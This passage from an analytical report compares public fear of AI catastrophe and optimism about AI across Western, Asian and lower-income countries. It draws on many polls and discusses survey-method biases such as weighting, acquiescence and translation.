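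An earlier survey of the same kind, by the Dutch organization Existential Risk Observatory, found that about 7% of Americans and 11% of the Dutch named AI without prompting. Its samples were much smaller than the British survey's, so the 4-point difference may be due to chance. But if fear of AI catastrophe were specific to English speakers, the Dutch would be unlikely to match or slightly exceed the Americans.

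British voters for Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, were the most likely to name AI, although the party's manifesto did not raise it as a danger. As with Republicans in the United States, one reason may be that they named climate change less often, which left room to name another threat.

### The same extinction question in six countries

The best direct comparison is a September 2026 poll for Politico. Public First asked more than 2,000 adults in each of six countries (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States) how great a risk there was that AI would destroy humanity. Irtafax, a Ukrainian-language news site, reports that 55–65% in each country saw at least a moderate risk, and 22–33% thought the risk very low or nonexistent.

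The French technology news site Clubic gives the French answers in full in *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité*. The American answers come from The Blaze.

| Risk that AI will destroy humanity | United States | France |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | 12.2% |
| Significant | 20% | 23.5% |
| Moderate | 26% | 26.6% |
| At least moderate | 63% | 62.3% |

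The shares of American and French respondents who gave one of the two strongest answers were about a point apart. Americans were 5 points more likely to call humanity's destruction almost certain, a gap that chance would not easily produce, while the French were slightly more likely to see a significant risk. Across all six countries, an average of 12% called it almost certain, so the average for the five countries other than the United States must be about 11%.

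According to Clubic, only Germans and Spaniards were clearly less worried than the French, so the highest figure, 65%, must belong to Britain or Canada. The three English-speaking countries are among the four most worried, which gives some support to the claim that fear of AI catastrophe is an English-speaking phenomenon. But they differ from France by a few points and from Germany and Spain by at most ten.

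Spaniards are the most hopeful public in the West about AI, yet a majority of them take seriously the risk that it will destroy humanity. In YouGov's 2025 poll, they were almost twice as likely as Americans to expect more benefits than drawbacks from AI, a difference of about 0.65 standard deviations. In another poll, at least 55% of Spaniards saw a moderate or greater risk that AI would destroy humanity, which puts them within about 0.2 standard deviations of Americans. The two polls were a year apart, so the news of September 2026 may have narrowed the gap.

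Support for a pause in developing more powerful AI was also similar across the six countries, ranging from 45.1% to 50.8%. There was a larger gap within the United States, where Harris and Trump voters were 14 points apart on the same question. In France, support was 56% among people planning to vote for the left-wing New Popular Front, 51% among supporters of the centrist Ensemble alliance and 48% among those of the far-right National Rally.

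About 53% of Britons and Canadians would accept their country falling behind in AI in return for safer development, compared with 42.6% of the French. Another 40.2% of the French would not accept this, including half of French men and 31% of French women. The French may feel they have more to lose because France has Mistral AI, which Politico considers Europe's strongest contender in advanced AI and which opposes a pause.

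### Fear of extinction and willingness to act

Public worry matters politically only if people act on it, and the English-speaking countries may not be special in this respect either. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked why years of warnings about extinction had not produced a mass movement. They want such a movement, and wrote the paper partly as a guide for campaigners.

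In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Across the five countries, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Their most common concerns about AI were its effects on relationships (60%) and jobs (57%). The paper reporting these results does not break down fear of catastrophe by country, so it can't show whether Americans and Britons were the most afraid.

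Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why extinction messages fail: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to care about a danger unconnected to their own experience. These tendencies should be as common in Warsaw as in Chicago, so they could help explain why so few people in any of YouGov's nine countries chose AI as a cause of extinction, but not why one country would be more afraid than another.

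To test the argument, they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages on October 20 and 21, 2025, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages, and so saw each message about 3.3 times on average. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from giving every message a high mark, as they could on a rating scale.

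Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked last or second-to-last in most groups. Adults aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth of six.

Because the method only ranks messages against each other, some theme has to come last, even if every message would have persuaded people to act. The test had no control group that read no message, and it recorded which messages people found compelling, not whether they later signed a petition or contacted a politician. Still, in one of the countries most worried about AI, extinction was a weaker appeal than job loss, so fear of extinction is evidently not the same as the will to campaign against it.

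Later British evidence suggests that warnings about extinction can change what people do. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* describes an Opinium poll from September 2026 in which almost one in four adults, and about a third of those aged 18 to 34, said they had cut back on AI or stopped using it because of warnings that it could threaten humanity. The poll also found that 37% wanted to pause the most powerful systems until there were stronger safeguards, and 18% wanted to stop developing them altogether. People may exaggerate such changes in a survey, and using a chatbot less is a much smaller step than joining a campaign. But the American test took place almost a year before senior AI researchers and executives were warning of disaster on the evening news.

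### Countries outside the West

The six countries in Politico's poll and the nine in YouGov's are all Western. The fear is common in France, Canada and the United States, but it could still be specific to the West. Testing that would require polls in Asia, Africa and Latin America that ask about extinction, and very few exist.

Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a database of 1,785 questions from 50 countries, sorts comparable questions into 37 groups. The table lists the groups closest to AI catastrophe, followed by two on general mood about AI.

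| Group of questions | Questions | Countries | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern about extinction | 3 | 1 | 54% |
| Perceived risk of extinction | 5 | 2 | 28% |
| Concern about extinction or catastrophe | 13 | 10 | 49% |
| Concern about superintelligence and loss of control | 12 | 10 | 62% |
| Feelings about AI | 161 | 37 | 50% |
| Risks and benefits | 124 | 37 | 54% |

The four groups on catastrophe contain 33 questions, less than 2% of the database. The two broadest each cover ten countries, with about one question per country. Several other groups, on subjects such as international rules and trust in technology companies, also have about ten questions from ten countries, which suggests that much of this material comes from a single multinational survey. If so, there are almost no repeated measurements of catastrophe fears outside one or two countries, and no way to tell whether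 those fears are growing.

The database's overview doesn't name the ten countries, so some may be in Asia, Africa or Latin America. The agreement figure is also an average across all ten, so 49% could reflect ten similar publics or five very worried ones and five calm ones.

Published national figures come overwhelmingly from rich Western countries. PauseAI's *Polls and surveys*, a list kept by a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI, includes a Public First poll in which Britons put the chance of extinction from AI at 9% and about half were worried about it. In a Ready Research poll, 80% of Australians called AI risk a global priority, and 64% wanted their government to focus on catastrophic outcomes, while 25% chose job losses. These results show that English-speaking publics readily express concern when asked, but there is no Indian or Nigerian poll with the same wording for comparison.

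Neither Public First's 15-country survey nor GlobeScan's question about the dangers of AI gives a figure for fear of extinction in each country, but they are the nearest substitutes. On GlobeScan's question, young Indians were as worried as young Americans.

If English-language news alone spread the worry, it should have reached India and Nigeria as well as Australia. English is an official language in both India and Nigeria, and much of their national press publishes in it, so many educated Indians and Nigerians can read the same warnings as Americans. Yet both countries were among the least concerned in Pew's survey. However, readers of English-language news are a minority in both countries, and Pew's question was about daily life, so those readers could still be as afraid of catastrophe as Americans are.

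## Why Asian and lower-income countries report more optimism

People in China, India, Indonesia and Nigeria tend to sound more hopeful about AI than Americans or Britons do, and the pattern continued in 2026. In a Pew survey of 37 countries, concern was especially widespread in high-income countries (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*).

People in poorer or faster-growing countries may be more optimistic about AI partly because they expect to gain more from it, trust their governments more, are younger on average, or hear fewer warnings. Differences in how pollsters find people and phrase questions may also contribute, since they can produce different percentages among people with the same opinions. Almost all of the evidence is about general attitudes to AI. The main exception is a survey of Chinese students that included a question about a threat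 to the human race.

### Expected gains

People who have watched living standards rise along with technology have reason to expect that to continue. According to Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*, an essay on Chinese attitudes to AI, China had no high-speed rail in 2003 and 50,000 kilometers of it by 2025, and mobile payments reached people who had never held a bank card. The Slovenian news article *Zakaj Kitajsko manj skrbi distopija umetne inteligence kot ZDA?*, which summarizes reporting by CNN, describes AI "digital employees" that help residents with local services and hotel robots that deliver parcels. It also cites a Morgan Stanley survey in which 80% of Chinese respondents used AI at least once a week, compared with 54% of Americans.

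Many jobs in poorer countries are also harder for current AI to do. *How Chinese make sense of the AI future*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that 72% of Chinese workers must be physically present to do their jobs, compared with 47% of Americans. By this rough calculation, the other 28% of Chinese workers and 53% of American workers have the jobs that today's AI threatens most directly.

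People in hopeful countries often worry more about losing their jobs, though they should worry less if these advantages explained their optimism. S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026) reports that about half of internet-using adults in both China and the United States thought AI might replace their jobs, as did two-thirds in India and South Korea. Yet India and South Korea had the lowest shares of people who were mainly concerned about AI in Pew's 2025 survey. *AI job fears vary across regions*, an article in the Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune, describes another study in which concern about job losses was highest in emerging economies.

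Indians were also the least likely to think that advancing science and medicine through AI is more important than protecting industries through regulation. In the survey that Ipsos ran for Google, 46% held this view, compared with an average of 58% across the 21 countries in Stanford HAI's figures. Expected gains may help to explain why people in these countries are hopeful, but they don't stop people from being afraid.

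### Trust in government

People may fear a powerful technology less if they expect someone competent to control it. In Ipsos's 2025 survey, 81% of Singaporeans, 76% of Indonesians, 73% of Malaysians, 70% of Thais and 65% of Indians trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. The survey average was 54%, and the US figure was 31%.

Stanford HAI's comparison leaves out China, but a survey by the consultancy Edelman found that 86% of Chinese respondents trusted their government to do the right thing, compared with 39% of Americans. Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, told CNN that Chinese people strongly believe the government will step in if anything goes seriously wrong. A 22-year-old business student in Beijing told CNN that the government was fully capable of managing AI's risks.

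Across countries, though, trust is only loosely related to worry. In 14 of the countries that both Ipsos and Pew surveyed in 2025, the correlation between trust in the government's regulation of AI and the share of people mainly concerned about AI is about −0.31. More trust goes with less concern, as expected, but with so few countries a correlation that size could easily be due to chance. Only 32% of Japanese and 46% of South Koreans trusted their governments on AI, yet both publics were less concerned than most. Mexicans were among the more trusting, at 67%, but their level of concern was about typical for Pew's survey. In Nigeria, concern was low even though less than half trusted their own country to regulate AI.

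Trust may also be partly a result of optimism. Someone who uses convenient AI services provided by the government may come to think better of it. Also, someone who tends to give favorable answers will rate both AI and the government highly.

Even where trust in government reduces worry, it should reduce worry about some dangers more than others. A government can punish scammers and restrain reckless companies, so people who trust it have reason to worry less about both. Trust is less reassuring to people who think nobody could control a sufficiently advanced AI system, unless they also expect the government to stop companies from building one. Trust therefore explains low general concern better than it explains low fear of extinction.

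People sometimes also trust foreign governments to regulate AI. The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) reports that in a striking number of the 37 countries in Pew's 2026 survey, people trusted China more than the United States or the European Union to do so. It lists Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka among them.

### Younger populations

In most countries, young adults are less concerned about AI than older adults, and lower-income countries have younger populations. However, the age difference between countries is too small to explain much of the difference in optimism. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, using quotas to match each country's mix of ages. About 47% of their Indian respondents and 30% of their American ones were under 35.

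In Pew's 2025 survey, 50% of Americans and 19% of Indians were mainly concerned, a gap of 31 points. Suppose that young and older adults were as far apart on concern as young and older Israelis were on excitement, which was also 31 points and was an unusually wide gap. The difference in age between the two populations would then account for

0.17 × 31 ≈ 5 points

of the gap between the countries.

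Young people are not reliably optimistic either. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61% in 2024, compared with 63% of those 65 and older. In China, a September 2025 Tencent Research Institute survey of more than 3,000 internet users found that the younger respondents were, the more anxiety they reported about their careers, according to ChinaTalk.

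### Exposure to warnings

Most of the best-known warnings about AI catastrophe come from American and British researchers and executives, and people elsewhere may hear fewer of them. The Chinese government also limits what people can read. Censors have removed posts about crashes involving self-driving cars, and state media have compared taxi drivers' fears for their jobs to the Luddite movement.

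The evidence on whether information about AI spreads worry is mixed. Lippert reports that awareness of AI is growing and that concern has also grown in some countries. But awareness was only weakly related to concern across the countries in Pew's 2025 survey. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) notes that highly educated people were both more aware of AI and more excited about it. Dreksler and colleagues' review found that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic, though they can also be more concerned about particular risks. People can hear a lot about AI without hearing that it might end humanity, so surveys would need to ask about those warnings directly to test whether they spread worry.

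### How a poll can overstate optimism

Polling can make a country's public look more hopeful about AI than it is. Online panels in poorer countries reach mostly urban, educated people. Some respondents have barely heard of AI and answer anyway. Others agree with whatever statement they read, and a translation can make one answer more attractive than it is in the original language.

Suppose a pollster asks whether AI has more benefits than drawbacks in a country where 30% of adults are educated city dwellers who are often online. Of this group, 60% honestly agree, compared with 41% of everyone else. This 19-point gap is realistic. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports the same gap in a King's College London survey, where 43% of university students but only 24% of the public thought AI was positive for humanity. The table adds the four distortions one at a time.

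| What happens in the poll | Share who agree |
|---|---|
| The pollster reaches a perfect sample and everyone answers honestly | 47% |
| Educated city dwellers make up 80% of the sample | 56% |
| One in ten respondents has barely heard of AI, and 70% of that group agree | 58% |
| 15% of respondents agree with any statement | 64% |
| The translation wins over a tenth of those who still disagree | 68% |

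The country would appear 21 points more optimistic than a country with the same opinions and a perfect poll. These effect sizes are invented, but none is extreme.

Weighting can reduce the first distortion, at a cost. In Lundgren and Tallberg's Indian sample of 2,060 people, 58% had a high level of education and only 5%, or about 107 people, had a low one. To make the sample resemble the country, the panel company Dynata gave some respondents more than 17 times the average weight. A standard formula estimates how many equally weighted people would give the same precision:

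effective sample = n / (1 + s²),

where n is the number of respondents and s is the standard deviation of the weights when their average is 1. For India, s is 2.39, so the 2,060 respondents are worth about 307. The margin of error on a share near 50% rises from about 2 points to nearly 6. The Chinese sample of 2,036 is worth about 1,925, because its weights varied much less. Weighting also can't make up for the less educated people who never join a panel, if their opinions differ from those of the few who do.

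Acquiescence inflates expressions of worry as well as hope. If it explained China's enthusiasm, Chinese respondents would also agree in large numbers that AI makes them nervous. Fewer than half did in Ipsos's 2025 survey. In the 2026 survey, 83% said that AI products excited them, according to the CNN report. Respondents who agree with everything would say AI makes them nervous, so they can make up at most half of the sample. Even if they made up half, 66% of the remaining Chinese respondents would be excited, twice the 33% of Americans who were.

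Lundgren and Tallberg's survey has clearer evidence that acquiescence affects Chinese answers to other questions. Respondents rated pairs of proposed AI rules from 1 to 7 and also had to choose one of each pair. Chinese respondents rated every kind of proposal higher than people in other countries did, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute to response style. When Chinese respondents had to choose, their preference for rules that promote safety over rules that promote innovation was too weak to distinguish from chance. A forced choice removes the effect of acquiescence because respondents can't agree with both options.

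The effects of translation are harder to measure because pollsters rarely test two translations of the same question. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) warn in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* that even within one language, simple differences in terminology can produce vastly different responses. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese respondent could take a question about AI safety to be about data leaks or national defense.

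### Online and in-person results for the same country

If online panels made lower-income countries look more hopeful, in-person surveys there should find less optimism. In 2025, Ipsos and Pew both asked whether people trusted their own government or country to regulate AI, which allows a partial test. Ipsos surveyed people online, while Pew interviewed Indians and Indonesians in person.

| Country | Ipsos | Pew | Difference |
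|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 76% | 74% | −2 |
| India | 65% | 89% | 24 |
| United States | 31% | 44% | 13 |

Indians were much more trusting in Pew's interviews than in the online survey, while Indonesians were about equally trusting in both. The two surveys worded their questions differently, which may explain some of the difference in the United States. If wording and other differences between the pollsters had raised Pew's figures by 13 points everywhere, Pew would have found 78% in India and 89% in Indonesia. It actually found 89% in India and 74% in Indonesia.

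India's less educated and rural majority may trust the government more than the people who join online panels do. Some Indians may also have been reluctant to criticize the government in a face-to-face interview. Either way, online panels aren't always biased toward optimism.

Indonesia better fits the suspicion that online surveys overstate optimism, since Indonesians seemed warier of AI in Pew's in-person interviews than in Ipsos's online survey. However, Pew asked people to weigh concern against excitement, while Ipsos asked about each separately. Neither pollster appears to have asked Indonesians the same question both in person and online, so the effect of interviewing in person can't be separated from the effect of the wording.

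### Models that combine people and countries

Statistical models can test several explanations at once. Lundgren and Tallberg modeled how strongly people thought AI needed regulation, using

support = country effect + effects of personal traits + error.

The traits include age, education, income, knowledge of AI, trust in government and whether a person sees AI as more of a risk than an opportunity. The country effect accounts for everything that people in a country share, from national income to the translation of the questionnaire. The model therefore compares Indians with other Indians, so a difference between India and Germany cannot be mistaken for the effect of age or education.

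Older, richer and more educated people supported regulation more, as did those who knew more about AI or saw it as risky. Trust in government made no significant difference. The analysis examined support for regulation rather than worry, so trust could still reduce worry, but it gives no sign that people who trust their government see less need for AI rules.

The model can't show why the countries differ, because its country effect combines all the national explanations. Seven countries are probably too few to separate them. A model with five national variables, such as income, trust, median age, internet access and response style, would use six of the seven data points, including one for the average level, and leave one to test the fit. The 47 countries in Gillespie and colleagues' study are a better basis for this comparison, but controlling for age and education, as the study did, rules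 out only those two explanations.

Lundgren and Tallberg found that people in China and India had the weakest preference for safety over innovation. They suggest that economic growth matters more to people in countries at an earlier stage of development. That is plausible for India, but Chinese respondents were also the strongest supporters of regulation overall, averaging 5.59 out of 7 compared with 5.40 for Americans and 4.77 for Indians. A tendency to agree with survey statements may have raised the Chinese average.

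Skewed samples don't seem to have produced these results. When Lundgren and Tallberg dropped the weights, which left a mostly highly educated Indian sample, the preference for safety in India and China was similar or slightly stronger. It was also slightly stronger among those who passed an attention check, which 53% of Indian and 31% of Chinese respondents failed.

### What the Chinese public thinks

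Chinese answers to general questions about concern over AI are among the most favorable anywhere, but they vary between polls. Asterisk cites Stanford HAI's finding that more than 85% of Chinese respondents saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, versus less than 45% of Americans. *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, gives 69% but doesn't name the survey.

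The pollsters also differ in their interests and limitations. The Tencent Research Institute belongs to a company that develops AI, and the *People's Daily*, which also polls young people, is the Communist Party's newspaper. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, ran surveys on AI in 2019 and 2023 that covered only urban residents. *Cognition and Empowerment* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) uses these surveys to study awareness and use of AI.

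Even so, Chinese polls record worry. In 2025, the *People's Daily* reported that 71.59% of the young people it polled were concerned about good jobs and the impact of AI. In Tencent's survey, nearly 80% worried that AI would devalue their professional skills. People evidently feel free to tell official pollsters that AI threatens their careers.

The Asterisk essay argues that much of the enthusiasm is a fear of being left behind. More than 24 million Chinese state-sector workers had lost their jobs by the end of 1999 as the government restructured its industries. Those who adapted fastest did best. The essay describes a lasting "last bus" mentality, in which people rush to adopt each new technology because they may not get another chance. It cites figures of 95% willing to accept AI and 49% expecting it to replace jobs. If both describe the same respondents, at least 44% were willing to accept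 a technology they expected to take jobs.

According to the essay, someone who finds AI useful and someone who thinks refusing it would be ruinous can both agree that it has more benefits than drawbacks. The argument is hard to test with existing polls. Asking whether people would prefer AI to advance more slowly could help, because people who see refusal as ruinous would be more likely to say yes.

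### Chinese students on extinction

The most direct evidence on AI catastrophe comes from an April 2024 survey of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking, China's two most prestigious universities (Corvino and Li 2024, in *Survey*). Only 17% agreed that AI could pose an extinction-level threat, while 64% disagreed and 19% were neutral or unsure. In YouGov's April 2023 retest, 44% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would end humanity. Counting every neutral or unsure student as agreeing would raise the student figure only to 36%.

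The comparison isn't exact. Corvino and Li list the question as "how worried are you" but report the answers as agreement, so it is unclear what the students responded to. Their version also says AI could "eventually" pose a threat, which is milder than YouGov's claim and should have been easier to accept. About three-quarters of American voters accepted a similar claim in AIPI's 2023 poll.

The students were no less worried than Americans about AI's effects on their daily lives. Corvino and Li used Rethink Priorities' wording and found that 31% of the students were worried, against 28% of American adults. The students had a neutral option, which 20% chose, so the gap may be meaningless, but the two groups clearly didn't differ on this question the way they did on extinction.

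The students may fear extinction less because they expect less from AI. Half agreed that it would one day be more intelligent than humans, while Rethink Priorities estimated that 67% of Americans thought this was at least moderately likely. The Center for Long-Term Artificial Intelligence, a Beijing research group run by the scientist Zeng Yi, surveyed Chinese students and scholars in AI-related fields. About 76% thought human-level or stronger AI was possible, but most did not expect it before 2050.

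When the students ranked possible causes of human extinction, AI came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. Rethink Priorities found much the same ranking in the United States. But when the students were asked which risks of AI concerned them most, existential risk got the second-most first-place votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy (27%). Like many Americans, they seem to regard AI catastrophe as serious but unlikely.

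They were less willing than Americans to pause AI development. Of those polled, 35% supported and 43% opposed a six-month worldwide pause on large AI systems, while 58–61% of Americans supported a pause in YouGov's polls. When Zeng's group asked a Chinese sample a similar question, 27% wanted to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and another 6% wanted to pause research on all large models.

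These results are weak evidence about China as a whole. Students at the top universities have better prospects than most people, and in the King's College London survey, British students were much more hopeful than the British public. If the same is true in China, other Chinese adults may be more worried than the students were. The survey of Chinese students also predates the incidents and warnings of 2026.

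Some students may also have given politically acceptable answers out of fear of the authorities, as Corvino and Li acknowledge. The survey was anonymous, but students gave their WeChat IDs to receive payment. Corvino and Li were most concerned about two questions with political implications, on which 85% wanted the government to regulate AI and 61% disagreed that AI would develop safely without cooperation between China and the United States. Both majorities match government policy. The extinction question is less sensitive, particularly since Chinese officials have themselves warned about AI risks.

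### Scientists and officials who voice the risks

Some Chinese experts are much more worried than the students. Carnegie Endowment (2024) found mounting evidence in research papers, public statements and government documents that Chinese scientists and policymakers shared Western researchers' fears of catastrophe, which had been unclear for years. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that experts in a new body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, appear genuinely concerned about catastrophic risks and may be influencing the country's leaders. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), one of China's top seven officials warned at Davos against unrestrained AI competition. Xi Jinping has said that China must not let AI "spiral out of control".

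Under Zaller's model, warnings from the top should have made attentive Chinese people more worried, but the government also promotes AI as an engine of growth and says it is managing the risks. While Trump's and Sanders's supporters in the United States hear opposing messages, people in China hear from one leadership that AI is promising and under supervision, and no opposition party tells them that the supervision is failing. The students' answers, which combined optimism with strong support for regulation, closely match this message.

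Official Chinese warnings about AI may also refer to dangers other than human extinction. The risks the government has begun to address include job losses, harm to mental health and threats to the Communist Party's hold on power. When Chinese leaders talk about losing control, they may mean control of society as much as control of machines, so a citizen could take such a warning seriously without becoming more afraid of extinction.
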